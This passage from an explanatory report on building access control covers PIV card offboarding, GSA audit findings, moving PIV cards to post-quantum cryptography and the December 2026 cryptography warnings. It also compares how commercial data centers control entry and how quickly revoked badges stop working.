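Large staff cuts in 2025 added to the work of collecting and disabling PIV cards. At the Federal Trade Commission, 134 full-time employees left in fiscal year 2024, and FTC OIG's *FTC Controls Over the Offboarding Process* (2025) put departures for calendar year 2025 at about 230. In June 2025, the IRS had nearly 21,500 employees on administrative leave after they accepted an offer to resign later, and it initially had no policy for collecting or disabling their cards. They were still employees, so a process that began only on their last official day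 would have left them with working cards for months.

### 32,179 refused attempts

Door systems also produce records that could help an agency notice misuse. Government Executive (2023) reported that GSA's inspector general audited card-reader data from 132 facilities and found that GSA was not monitoring the data for signs of risk. The readers recorded 32,179 failed attempts in the two years to 28 February 2022.

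A failed attempt means the system refused to open the door, so it is not by itself an intrusion. Ortega would cause one by tapping a card at a colleague's laboratory, arriving outside permitted hours or using an expired card. GSA said it had expected more refusals than usual in this period, because the pandemic had closed the offices where people renewed their cards. The total averages about one refusal per facility every three days, which is not obviously alarming for buildings that many people enter each day.

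The pattern of attempts is more informative than the total. If a former contractor's card fails at three buildings in one night, security staff should find out who has it. Repeated failures by a current employee at one door may only mean that somebody forgot to update the access control list. The data also miss some intrusions, because using a borrowed but valid card at a door without a PIN or biometric check is recorded as a successful entry.

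The inspector general recommended that GSA use the data to identify people with many failed attempts and issue guidance on how to respond. Both recommendations are now closed.

### The 2026 audit of GSA's entrances

In the most recent audit, GSA OIG examined whether GSA had installed systems that electronically authenticate PIV cards at every active entrance to its facilities. The public version of *GSA Is Not Consistently Addressing Deficient Security Fixtures at GSA-Controlled Facilities* (March 2026) does not include the answer, because the office redacted the detailed findings to protect the buildings. It also redacted the number of facilities that auditors visited between March and October 2024. The auditors chose the facilities themselves from five metropolitan areas, so even the full results would not give a compliance rate for GSA's 8,621 facilities.

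The public version concludes that GSA was not consistently fixing deficient security fixtures (equipment that is part of a building or firmly attached to it). It attributes this to management as well as funding. One facility manager told the auditors that "GSA never manages security in buildings", although GSA's rules gave facility managers security duties. Another, who had run a building for more than three years, wrongly believed that GSA had handed responsibility for security to the largest tenant.

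GSA's security office was supposed to attend the tenant committees' meetings and track the measures they approved, but its chief said his staff were not being invited. The committees often voted against paying for repairs or new equipment because doing so could raise their rent. When GSA had to pay alone, security projects competed with emergency repairs for funding.

GSA agreed to assess deficient fixtures nationwide and make a plan to repair, replace or install them. If the assessment includes door readers, it could give GSA the kind of baseline for its own buildings that OMB still lacks for the government as a whole.

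## Moving PIV cards to post-quantum cryptography

Even a well-run door system is secure only if nobody can work out a card's private key from its public key. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do this for every public-key method that PIV cards now use. NIST has started to draft replacements. In December 2026, US officials warned that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography already in use.

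### How an attacker could imitate a card

A quantum computer uses the behavior of matter at very small scales to solve a few kinds of problem much faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Shor's algorithm, a quantum method, can break RSA by factoring large numbers and can also derive elliptic-curve private keys.

Ortega's public key in the toy version of RSA was (33, 3), and it is stored in the card authentication certificate. NIST's *Interfaces for Personal Identity Verification (Working Draft)* confirms that anyone can read this certificate without a PIN. An attacker who reads it factors 33 into 3 and 11, then calculates the private key, 7, the same way the key-maker did. The attacker puts that key and a copy of the certificate on a blank chip. When a PKI-CAK door sends the challenge 5, the chip returns the right answer, 14. The door opens because the certificate is genuine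 and nobody has revoked it.

Requiring a PIN would not stop this attacker, who could derive the PIV authentication key in the same way and program the chip to accept any PIN. That key's certificate can also be read without a PIN, but only through the card's contacts or the virtual contact interface, so it is harder to collect from a distance.

A fingerprint comparison would stop a stranger from using the imitation card, as long as the issuer's signing key was safe. If the attacker also derived that key, they could sign a record of their own fingerprint under Ortega's identifier. With a certification authority's key, they could create valid certificates for cards that no agency issued.

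No quantum computer powerful enough to break the public-key cryptography on today's PIV cards is known to exist. OMB director Vought (2026) wrote in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a memorandum to agencies, that one may arrive in the coming decade. GSA's *Shatterproof Digital Identity* (2025) gives two estimates, 5 to 10 years and 10 to 15 years, and adds "or even sooner" to the longer one.

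### What an attacker can gain by recording data now

Some attackers already collect encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later, but this is less of a threat to door access. Suppose someone records Ortega's tap at the laboratory today and gets a quantum computer in 2036. The recorded signature answers a challenge that the door will not send again. The attacker could derive the private key from the recorded certificate, but a PIV card lasts at most six years, so Ortega's current card will have expired by then.

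An encrypted email that a cardholder receives today may still need to be secret in 2036. The key management key on the PIV card protects such messages. An attacker who records them now could later use a quantum computer to derive that private key from the public key in its certificate and read them all. Agencies therefore have reason to replace encryption first, even though no quantum computer can yet break it.

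Some door transactions also contain data that stays sensitive for years. A reader that uses on-card fingerprint comparison sends a fingerprint template to the card by radio, over a channel that relies on elliptic-curve keys. Someone who recorded the exchange could use a quantum computer to decrypt it years later, when the cardholder's fingerprints would still be the same.

For most doors, an agency only needs to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography before an attacker has a quantum computer that can break the current algorithms. That could still be difficult, given how slowly agencies adopted PKI-CAK.

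### The new algorithms

In August 2024, NIST published standards for ML-DSA and ML-KEM, the two algorithms it proposes to use on PIV cards. ML-DSA produces digital signatures, so it could be used to answer a door reader's challenge or sign a certificate. ML-KEM lets two parties establish a secret key for encryption, so it could be used for the card's key management key.

Both depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One way to understand the difficulty is to think of a set of equations with small errors in the answers. Suppose the secret numbers are x = 3 and y = 5, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder on division by 17. Two equations give:

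2x + 7y = 41, which leaves 7.

4x + y = 17, which leaves 0.

Anyone who knows these answers can find x and y with school algebra. The key-maker then adds 1 to the first answer and subtracts 1 from the second, and publishes 8 and 16 (the remainder that stands for −1). The same algebra then gives x = 4 and y = 0, which is wrong. With two unknowns, an attacker can try every small error. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of ML-DSA, has 1,024 unknowns, and no published method solves a problem of that size in a practical amount of time, even on a quantum computer.

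### NIST's working drafts

On 12 June 2026, NIST released working drafts of three documents: the two parts of SP 800-73 that define the card's data and commands, and SP 800-78, which lists its permitted algorithms. They propose a dual-stack card, which would hold the old keys and the new ones side by side. In an accompanying overview, NIST lists what has to change:

| Part of the PIV system | Today | Proposed change |
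|---|---|---|
| Key references, the one-byte labels that tell the card which key to use | One for each key, such as 9E for card authentication | Add references for the new keys |
| Certificate containers | One for each existing certificate | Add containers for the new certificates |
| The command that sends the card a challenge | Supports RSA and elliptic-curve operations | Support ML-DSA signatures and ML-KEM |
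| The command that generates a key pair | Returns the public key in a format specific to RSA or elliptic curves | Return a more general format |
| Signed data, such as the CHUID and fingerprint records | RSA or elliptic-curve signatures | Permit ML-DSA signatures |

An old door reader could keep using key reference 9E and receive a signature it can already verify, while a new reader could request an ML-DSA signature. This would let agencies replace cards and readers in any order.

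It would also leave a weakness while doors accept both. An attacker who had derived Ortega's old private key could build a chip that presented only that key, and a door that fell back to RSA would open. In his memorandum, Vought advises agencies to make sure devices can be set to accept only suitable algorithms, which prevents such downgrade attacks. A building could apply this rule to Ortega as soon as it had registered the new key. For visitors from other agencies, it would have to wait until those agencies had replaced their cards. If the last agency stopped issuing old cards at the end of 2029, some could remain valid until the end of 2035.

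The biggest uncertainty for physical access is whether PIV cards will get a post-quantum key for card authentication, the function behind PKI-CAK. NIST lists it only "if that functionality is determined to be in scope". If NIST left it out, an agency that wanted post-quantum protection at its doors would have to use the PIV authentication key, which requires a PIN. If NIST also dealt with secure messaging separately, as it may, the virtual contact interface would not offer a wireless alternative at first. Everyone would then have to insert a card and type a PIN, which would be slow at a busy entrance.

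NIST describes the drafts as preliminary working materials rather than formal public drafts. Its draft of SP 800-78, *Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Sizes for Personal Identity Verification* (2026), has no closing date for comments, and in late July its history still listed only the June version.

The overview also does not name particular versions of ML-DSA or ML-KEM, known as parameter sets. The choice will affect how much data the card has to send. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Sizes for Personal Identity Verification (Working Draft)*, a version of SP 800-78 from before the June release, lists only RSA and elliptic-curve keys.

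### Larger signatures at the door

An ML-DSA-44 public key is 1,312 bytes long and a signature is 2,420 bytes, according to Regenscheid's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (2026). A raw signature with P-256, the 256-bit elliptic curve that PIV cards can use, is 64 bytes. Vought's memorandum puts ML-DSA signatures at about 1 to 2 kilobytes, which is too low even for ML-DSA-44, the smallest version.

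The basic speed for contactless cards is 106,000 bits per second. At eight bits per byte, the ML-DSA-44 signature takes:

2,420 × 8 ÷ 106,000 = 0.18 seconds.

The P-256 signature takes 0.005 seconds. Contactless cards can also use faster rates, up to 848,000 bits per second in common equipment, if both the card and the reader support them:

| Data the card sends | Bytes | Time at 106 kbit/s | Time at 848 kbit/s |
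|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 signature | 64 | 0.005 s | 0.001 s |
| RSA-2048 signature | 256 | 0.02 s | 0.002 s |
| ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,420 | 0.18 s | 0.02 s |
| ML-DSA-87 signature | About 4,600 | 0.35 s | 0.04 s |
| ML-DSA-44 signature, plus the public key and authority's signature in a certificate | 6,152 | 0.46 s | 0.06 s |

These times exclude the overhead of the radio exchange. A standard short response from a smart card carries at most 256 bytes, so the card would need ten responses to send an ML-DSA-44 signature. The last row also excludes the certificate's names, dates and other details.

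With preregistration, the card does not have to send its certificate, because the door system already has a copy. Replacing P-256 with ML-DSA-44 would then add a little under two minutes to the total transmission time for the 600 employees at a single turnstile, at the basic rate. Without preregistration, it would add about four and a half minutes. Both are small compared with the 20 to 40 minutes that the checks took with the older PIV cards.

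The wire from the reader to the controller could cause a longer delay than the radio link from the card. Some older serial connections run at 9,600 bits per second, so sending the ML-DSA-44 signature over them takes about two seconds. An agency could avoid this delay with a faster connection or a reader that verifies signatures itself.

The chip also has to compute the signature. With ML-DSA, it generates a candidate signature, checks whether it would reveal anything about the private key, and starts again if it would. ML-DSA-44 needs about four attempts on average, but the number varies, so two taps of the same card could take noticeably different times. Only tests on real cards and readers can show whether the difference would bother people at a door.

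An agency could avoid the large signatures by using symmetric keys, as many commercial access cards do. Regenscheid says quantum computers threaten symmetric keys much less. But NIST has deprecated this option for PIV cards, and Vought tells agencies to avoid protocols based on symmetric keys.

### GSA's pilots

GSA has shown that a PIV card can hold a post-quantum key. In an experiment reported in June 2025, GSA worked with the identity company Unifyia to issue credentials with Dilithium, the algorithm from which NIST developed ML-DSA. The card maker NXP supplied trial firmware for one of its chips. Issuing a card took about two minutes with the smallest version of Dilithium and three to four minutes with the two larger ones, compared with two and a half minutes for 3072-bit RSA.

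The team signed documents with the new keys and verified the signatures. It did not test door access, and it could not test computer login because neither Windows nor macOS supported Dilithium on smart cards. The same NXP card could not be used for login with 3072-bit RSA either, so part of the problem was a general lack of software support for larger keys.

GSA also tested encrypted web connections using X25519, which it described as a hybrid of old and new cryptography. X25519 alone is an ordinary elliptic-curve method, so this test provided no evidence about post-quantum protection.

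Work on door systems has since begun. According to Vought's memorandum, GSA is working with interested agencies to test access systems for both buildings and computers. Quantum Computing Report says GSA's laboratory for door systems is expanding its tests to cover post-quantum readers and cards, and products that pass will go on the Approved Products List. A working group on federal identity systems first met on 12 August 2026, with 40 participants from 17 agencies. GSA has warned that upgrading door systems will take time and require cooperation from vendors.

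### The federal deadlines

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026 to speed up the government's move to post-quantum cryptography. Two days later, OMB issued Vought's memorandum, M-26-15, which tells agencies how to carry it out. Agencies had 120 days, until 22 October, to submit their plans. The main stages are:

| Deadline | What agencies must move |
|---|---|
| End of 2030 | Methods for establishing encryption keys in priority systems |
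| 2031 | Digital signatures in priority systems |
| 2035 | Remaining systems, depending on risk and the products available |

Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030, but the memorandum still gives agencies until 2035 for lower-priority systems.

Priority systems include high-impact systems, the government's most valuable information assets and any others an agency considers especially vulnerable. Vought specifically tells agencies to include logical access control systems, which control who can log in to computers, if they use vulnerable public-key methods. He does not give door systems the same priority. An agency could still treat the PACS at Haddad's server building as a priority because of what it protects. Its challenge-response checks would then face the 2031 deadline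 because they use digital signatures. Otherwise, the agency could wait until 2035.

Vought requires agencies to buy door systems from the Approved Products List. A place on the list does not guarantee post-quantum protection, because the list was created for products that work with today's cards. An agency that replaces its readers now should also ask whether the manufacturer can add ML-DSA through a software update, or it may have to replace them again within a few years.

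The memorandum does not apply to national security systems. Their owners follow rules from the National Security Agency (NSA), which require new purchases to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027, according to Otto.

In October 2026, NIST published its final plan for retiring the old algorithms, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030 (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that NIST will ban them after 2035 (*NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). The earlier development text for PIV algorithms still permits 3072-bit RSA and both elliptic curves from 2031 onward, with no end date for the curves, so NIST will have to reconcile the two documents.

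Agencies also cannot wait until just before the deadline to change the cards. A card issued to Tran in December 2026 could remain valid until December 2032, after the deadline for signatures in priority systems. Her agency would have to replace it early or find another way for her to use those systems.

### The December 2026 warnings

The plans assumed the main danger was a future quantum computer. On 2 December 2026, however, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not name the affected algorithms.

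The NSA published separate guidance for national security systems the same day. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, quotes its advice to look for algorithms outside the NSA's approved lists, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. One such curve is P-256, which PIV cards may use for authentication. But Garrett points out that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm of each kind, so an unlisted algorithm is not necessarily insecure. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA did not say in the guidance that any of the algorithms had been broken. The NSA also suggests 3072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap.

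Cryptographers have drawn different conclusions. Valsorda (2026) inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, while RSA and P-384 might be acceptable for now. Soghoian (2026) collected other accounts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Cryptographer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Former NSA official Rob Joyce thought people were reading too much into the warnings. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Cook (2026) noted in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* that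 the rumors had become more specific by 5 December, but officials had not confirmed them.

Even if P-256 is "broken" in the cryptographer's sense, an attacker may not be able to copy a card. The best published attack needs roughly 2¹²⁸ steps. A new attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be about 270 million times faster, but a machine performing a billion billion steps per second would still take about 40,000 years to complete it. If the new attack needed only 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would finish in two weeks. Nobody outside the group that knows about the discoveries can judge the danger to a particular door without knowing how many steps the attack actually needs.

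If the attack is practical, a thief could imitate a card with a P-256 key without a quantum computer. This would be a problem for agencies that chose elliptic-curve keys because they are faster at doors. It would also put secure messaging at risk on cards that use P-256 for it. A card with RSA keys from an issuer that also used RSA would be safe from an attack that worked only on P-256.

Anthropic published research on 30 November about lattice cryptography, the basis of ML-DSA and ML-KEM. According to Otto, Anthropic said its method posed no practical threat but made the company somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run. NIST (2026) assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to move to them faster, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian notes that NIST also promised a faster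 schedule for retiring the old algorithms, so the dates it set in October may soon change.

Agencies cannot yet order a standard PIV card with ML-DSA keys, but the PIV specifications already allow P-384 or 3072-bit RSA instead of P-256 on new cards. Either would be a sensible precaution against the reported weakness if an agency's door readers can process these cards quickly enough, but neither would protect against a quantum computer.

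## How commercial data centers control entry

FIPS 201 binds only federal agencies, so a company that runs commercial data centers can choose its own badges. Suppose Tran leaves federal contract work for a job replacing failed drives at one. The steps she must take to reach a server, and how quickly someone can revoke her access, depend largely on whether her employer owns the building or rents space in it.

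### From the fence to a rack at a cloud company

If Tran works for Microsoft, her access starts with a request in a ticketing system. According to Microsoft's *Datacenter physical access security*, the data center's managers approve a request only for a business need and a limited time. Staff verify her identity before they give her a badge. She then passes these points on her way to a server:

1. **The fence.** A steel and concrete fence surrounds the site, and guards and cameras watch the gate.
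2. **The building.** Security officers staff the entrance. To go further, Tran must pass a two-factor check that includes a biometric.
3. **Highly sensitive areas.** These require another two-factor check.
4. **The server floor.** She needs prior approval and goes through full-body metal detection. She can bring in only approved devices.
5. **The rack.** Cameras film the front and back of every rack. If she needs a metal key, she can check one out only if her badge has the right access level, and she may not take it off the site.
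6. **The way out.** She goes through metal detection again when she leaves the floor, then through a final checkpoint.

If Tran loses a key, Microsoft may have to change the lock on one rack or, at worst, every lock in the facility. This is one reason the company relies mainly on badges and biometrics, which it can cancel immediately.

Entry checks will not stop an authorized technician from pocketing a drive. The exit search addresses this problem, which NIST's facility guidelines do not cover. Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* also describes planning for an attacker who already has legitimate access to the floor.

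Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, controls exit as well as entry. Staff must pass at least two two-factor checks to reach the server floor, according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*. According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, each person must pass a multi-factor check to enter a server room and use a badge to leave. An alarm alerts the security center if someone enters without authenticating or leaves without badging out. AWS therefore has the exit records that a federal facility would need to know whether Haddad is still inside.

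Google uses physical barriers against tailgating at its data centers. *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) describes a circle lock, a tubular doorway that holds one person at a time. At some layers of the building, an employee swipes a badge and steps into the lock, which checks the badge and scans the employee's eyes. At the vehicle entrance, the gate must close behind each vehicle before the next driver can badge in.

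These companies disclose less about how they vet people. AWS says it verifies education and previous employment, and runs background checks "in some cases", depending on the job and the level of access. Microsoft says its security officers undergo background checks. Federal rules require an investigation of every PIV cardholder.

Visitors get much less freedom than employees. At Microsoft, an escorted visitor's badge opens no doors, and it expires within 24 hours if the visitor takes it home. Microsoft reviews its access lists every quarter. AWS ends a person's access when the approved period runs out, even if that person still works there.

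### A rented cage at Equinix

In colocation, one company provides the building, power, cooling and guards, and its customers install their own servers in locked cages or cabinets. Cloud companies use colocation too. Google Cloud, for example, says it keeps some servers in third-party data centers.

Suppose Tran works for a bank that rents a cage from Equinix, a colocation provider that calls its data centers IBXs. The bank's administrator gives her permission to enter through Equinix's online portal. Equinix's *Visiting an IBX* describes the remaining steps. Tran completes a security profile, and during a visit the guards enroll her biometrics and give her a permanent card. After that, she checks in with a QR code or a phone app and goes through the turnstiles with her card, a biometric or both. Equinix requires at least two factors to enter the building, according to its *Platform Security*.

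On her first visit, she must also show a government photo ID that matches the name on the visitor list, according to Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX*. Equinix therefore checks that she is the person the bank named and leaves the bank to decide whether she is trustworthy.

The bank also decides where Tran can go and what she can do there. Equinix's *IBX Access Permissions* describes separate permissions for buildings, cages and cabinets, with optional end dates for cage and cabinet access. "Full" access covers every cage the bank has in that building, including any it adds later, and lets the holder bring guests and remove equipment. The bank would be wiser to give Tran access to one cage and withhold the right to remove equipment.

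Equinix offers stronger protection as a custom order. A customer can require two authorized people to present their credentials within a set time before a cage opens, or require everyone to use a reader to leave. The customer can also add a card and PIN reader to a standard cabinet or, with approval, replace Equinix's equipment on its cage with its own access system. A federal agency could use this last option to install a PIV reader, although its staff would still need to pass Equinix's checks to reach the cage.

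### Cards that send a fixed number

The public descriptions from Microsoft, AWS and Google do not identify the technology in their badges. Equinix calls its card a proximity card, but the name alone does not show whether the card can be copied. The term often means an older card that sends a fixed number, though *Card Access Control Systems* (2025), from New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, notes that people sometimes use "prox card" for newer contactless devices too. Withholding the details makes it harder for an attacker to prepare, but it also keeps outsiders from judging how secure the badges are.

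Old 125 kHz proximity cards send the same number to every reader that powers them, so a copy works as well as the original, as with the CHUID. Unlike the CHUID, these cards usually have no signature to help rule out invented numbers.

Adding a PIN does not always help. GCSB warns that some systems store the PIN on the card without encryption, so someone who copies the card may get both factors. The chip on a PIV card checks the PIN internally and never outputs it.

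Older access cards are still common. HID, a card maker, and IFSEC Global surveyed more than 1,200 security professionals between November 2023 and January 2024, according to Security Buyer's *New State of Physical Access Control Report from HID*. Campus ID News reported that one in three organizations still supported 125 kHz cards and nearly 30% used magnetic stripes. Only 16% used MIFARE DESFire and 18% used Seos, two newer encrypted products. The survey covered many kinds of organization, so it does not measure how common the older cards are in data centers.

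### Shared secret keys

Most encrypted access cards use symmetric keys, which NIST has deprecated for PIV. The card answers a random challenge, as a PIV card does, but the door checks the answer by repeating the calculation.

A toy version shows how this works. Suppose the site's master key is 29 and Tran's card number is 12. The company multiplies the two and keeps the last two digits:

29 × 12 = 348, which leaves 48.

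It stores 48 on the card as Tran's personal key. When she taps the card, the door sends the challenge 5, and the card calculates:

48 × 5 = 240, which leaves 40.

The reader has the master key, so it can read the card number, work out the personal key and get 40 too. It opens the door because the answers match. (Multiplication is easy to undo, so real systems use a cipher such as AES, which has no known practical way to recover the key from the answers.)

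Giving each card a different key is called key diversification. An attacker who extracts the key 48 from Tran's card can imitate only that card, but an attacker who extracts the master key 29 from a reader can calculate the key for every card at the site. For example, the key for card number 13 is 77, the last two digits of 29 × 13 = 377.

The reader therefore needs careful protection. Britain's National Protective Security Authority advises in its *User Guide on Token and Reader Procurement* (2024) that any key in a reader should be in a secure part located inside the site perimeter. GCSB recommends that agencies consider secure access modules, tamper-resistant chips that store the keys and do the calculations. An operator can also keep the keys on a central server, but must then protect that server and keep it reachable.

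A PIV door avoids this problem because it needs only public keys to check a card, so an attacker who takes the reader apart will not find a secret they could use to imitate anyone's card. SecureIDNews' *Is cryptography the future of physical access control?* reported that NIST's William MacGregor made this argument when others proposed symmetric keys as a faster option. He also thought public keys might be easier to manage.

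The difference grows when several organizations share cards. Pomcor argues that federal agencies moved to public keys to let employees enter one another's buildings, rather than to improve security. MacGregor also worked on a compromise that would load a separate symmetric key onto a PIV card for each door system the cardholder uses. If 500 cardholders each used 20 door systems, agencies would need to create and protect 10,000 shared keys, compared with only 500 key pairs if they used public keys.

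A company that issues all the cards and runs all the doors has less need for public keys and can use faster symmetric-key cards. The cards' security then depends on how the installer sets them up. In *Making sure your door access control system is secure*, its advice to building owners, the security-testing firm Pen Test Partners recommends encryption keys that are unique to each installation. It notes that HID's older iCLASS cards use a publicly known encryption key.

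The firm also warns against leaving support for older cards enabled. If Tran's company buys encrypted cards but its readers still accept older ones, an attacker may be able to bypass the encryption by copying her identifying data onto an insecure card.

Even a well-configured card can be vulnerable to a relay attack. One attacker holds a hidden reader near Tran's card while another stands at the door with a device that imitates a card. The devices pass the door's challenge to Tran's card and send its answer back. The answer is fresh and correct, so the door opens. A PKI-CAK door would have the same weakness, because the attackers do not need to learn the private key. GCSB says the system can defend against this by checking how far away the card is, but few systems do. A biometric check at the door would also stop the attackers.

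### Phones as badges

Phone credentials may bring public-key cryptography to more commercial doors. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, released a common specification called Aliro in February 2026 (*Introducing Aliro 1.0*, 2026). Aliro uses public-key cryptography between the phone and the reader, works with Apple, Google and Samsung wallets, and has a product certification program. It also supports ultra-wideband radio, which can measure distance and could therefore help against relay attacks.

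Aliro makes phones and readers compatible, but the employer still has to decide whose phone gets a credential and how to verify that person's identity. PIV standardizes these decisions too. Federal agencies can also put credentials on phones. NIST's *Physical Access*, an appendix on derived PIV credentials, permits agencies to use these credentials at doors if they support PKI-CAK.

Cards will probably remain in use for some time. In HID's 2026 survey, 84% of end users kept physical credentials as part of their mobile deployment, according to International Security Journal's *HID reveals its 2026 State of Security and Identity Report*.

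### What outside auditors examine

Data center operators often point customers to three kinds of outside review. In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and independent bodies certify companies that follow it. FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services for federal use.

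Microsoft's *Datacenter security* lists the physical security controls in the company's February 2025 SOC 2 report. They cover how people get access, how staff verify them, how managers review the access list, what mechanisms control the doors, and how cameras monitor the site. AWS says its auditors may watch entrances, review camera footage and test electronic access devices.

These reviews can catch the kind of failure that inspectors general found in federal buildings. For example, an auditor could choose 25 people who left Microsoft during the year and compare their departure times with the times their badges stopped working. If the company promised to remove access immediately and four badges still worked the next day, the auditor could report an exception.

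SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP don't require a particular badge. Under SOC 2, a company designs its own controls to meet the criteria, and under ISO/IEC 27001, it chooses controls to suit the risks it has assessed. FedRAMP has based its requirements on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security controls. The catalog calls for a list of authorized people, checks at entry points, logs and escorts for visitors, but lets organizations decide how strong their badges should be. A data center with fixed-number cards could therefore pass if its auditor judged that guards and biometrics made up for the cards' weakness.

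Schellman, a certification firm, certified that Equinix's management system for running its data centers conforms to ISO/IEC 27001:2022. The certificate gives customers some assurance about the guards and turnstiles, but it does not cover whether a customer such as a bank removes former employees from its own access list.

According to its *SOC FAQs*, AWS issues SOC 2 reports twice a year, each covering 12 months, and makes them available to customers. The public can read a more general version, the SOC 3 report.

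### Federal and commercial practice compared

The federal column describes what the rules require, which many buildings have not achieved. The other columns rely mostly on the companies' own accounts.

| | Federal practice with PIV | Cloud companies | Equinix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity proofing | Two identity documents and biometric checks at later visits | Microsoft verifies identity before giving access | Government photo ID that matches the visitor list |
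| Vetting | At least a Tier 1 investigation for every cardholder | AWS runs background checks in some cases | Checks on guards; customers decide about their own staff |
| Resistance to copying | Strong with PKI-CAK, weak if the reader takes only a number | Card technology not public | Proximity card of unspecified security |
| Factors at the innermost door | Three for an Exclusion area, possibly counted across several doors | At least two at AWS server rooms | At least two for the building; cage and cabinet checks vary |
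| Revocation | Issuer has 18 hours; a door may take up to 18 more to learn of it | Automatic when employment ends at AWS | Customer's administrator must act |
| Use across organizations | Any agency can authenticate the card | Designed for the company's own sites | Many customers share one provider's system |
| Product testing | Agencies must buy from GSA's Approved Products List | Company chooses | Company chooses |
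| Independent audit | GAO and inspectors general, with many findings public | Regular SOC 2 audits, with details for customers | ISO/IEC 27001 certification and other outside audits |

Federal practice is stronger on the card itself. The card has a public specification, every holder undergoes an investigation, and a door can authenticate the card without storing a secret. Private operators can also buy tested products. In Britain, for instance, NPSA's *Automated Access Control Systems Pedestrian Evaluation Schemes* provides standards for testing cards, readers and keypads. But private operators can usually choose whether to require such tests.

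The large cloud companies appear to have stronger controls beyond the card itself. They limit access by time, track exits, search people who leave, and use barriers that admit one person at a time. This is easier for them because one company can design the building, employ the guards and set the budget. In a shared federal building, the tenants' committee has to agree to new security measures.

The number of factors is harder to compare. Microsoft counts a badge and a biometric as two, but if the badge sends only a fixed number, it would not count under NIST's reasoning, leaving only the biometric. The biometric could still keep out a stranger with a copied badge. The factors counted for entry to a federal server room may include a fingerprint that Haddad gave at an outer door hours earlier, whereas a circle lock scans the eyes of the person standing in it.

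### A technician dismissed at 5 p.m.

If Tran's employer dismisses her but forgets to take her badge, requiring a PIN and fingerprint as well will not keep her out, because she can still provide both. The access system must revoke her permission to enter.

AWS automatically revokes an employee's access to its data centers when her record in the personnel system is ended. If her manager ends the record at 5 p.m. on Monday, she should lose access almost at once, but she may keep it for another 16 hours if the personnel office waits until 9 a.m. on Tuesday.

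Tran's access at Equinix remains active until the bank's administrator removes it, which the administrator could do from a phone at 5:01 p.m. But if nobody tells the administrator until Tuesday morning, Tran can return at 8 p.m. on Monday, check in with a valid QR code and pass the biometric check. With "Full" access, she could also bring guests and leave with equipment. Equinix turns off access after 365 days without a check-in, so an overlooked account could work for another year, or longer if she keeps visiting. CoreSite, another colocation provider, deactivates long-term badges after 90 days without use.

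Now suppose instead that Tran is still a federal contractor with a PIV card, and that her employer notifies the agency at 5 p.m. Her own agency can remove her from its access control list immediately. A second agency where she also works may hear of her dismissal only through the revocation of her certificates:

| Door | What happens after the dismissal | When it refuses Tran |
|---|---|---|
| AWS server room | Manager closes her personnel record at 5 p.m. | About 5 p.m. on Monday |
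| Bank's cage at Equinix | Administrator removes her at 9 a.m. | About 9 a.m. on Tuesday |
| Her own agency | Staff remove her from the local list at 5 p.m. | About 5 p.m. on Monday |
| Second agency, with PKI-CAK | Issuer takes the full 18 hours, and the door system takes another 18 to refresh | 5 a.m. on Wednesday |
| Second agency, with a reader that takes only a number | Somebody there has to remove her from the list | Unknown |

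The second agency depends on the employer's notice, the issuer, the certification authority and its own door system. A delay at any of them can leave Tran's card working longer. But a single revocation can stop the card at every federal door that checks revocation status, even if the door's owner doesn't know her employer. If she had separate badges from five colocation providers, someone would have to cancel five accounts.

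Private companies also sometimes fail to revoke access promptly when employees leave. For *The State of Physical and Digital Identity in the Enterprise*, HID and the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, surveyed 500 IT and cybersecurity decision-makers in five countries. Security Management's *Complex, Siloed Physical–Digital Identity Management Creates Fragile Security Posture* reports that nearly 95% said they could revoke a departing employee's physical and computer access within 24 hours, but 35% had experienced delays or failures in the previous two years. In addition, 22% reported unauthorized access through credentials that nobody had revoked or that no longer had a clear owner, though the two groups may overlap. HID sells access systems, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and the figures cover computer accounts as well as doors.

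An agency could shorten the delay by connecting its personnel records to both its door system and its card issuer. One update to those records at 5 p.m. would then remove Tran from the local list and start the revocation that other agencies rely on. For a contractor, the agency would still need the contractor's employer to report the dismissal.

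## Whether PIV fits facilities that guard frontier model weights

An AI company that keeps frontier model weights in its own building can choose its badges as freely as any other private data center operator. But it may face far more capable attackers, and its losses are harder to reverse because it cannot take back a copied model.

### RAND's five security levels

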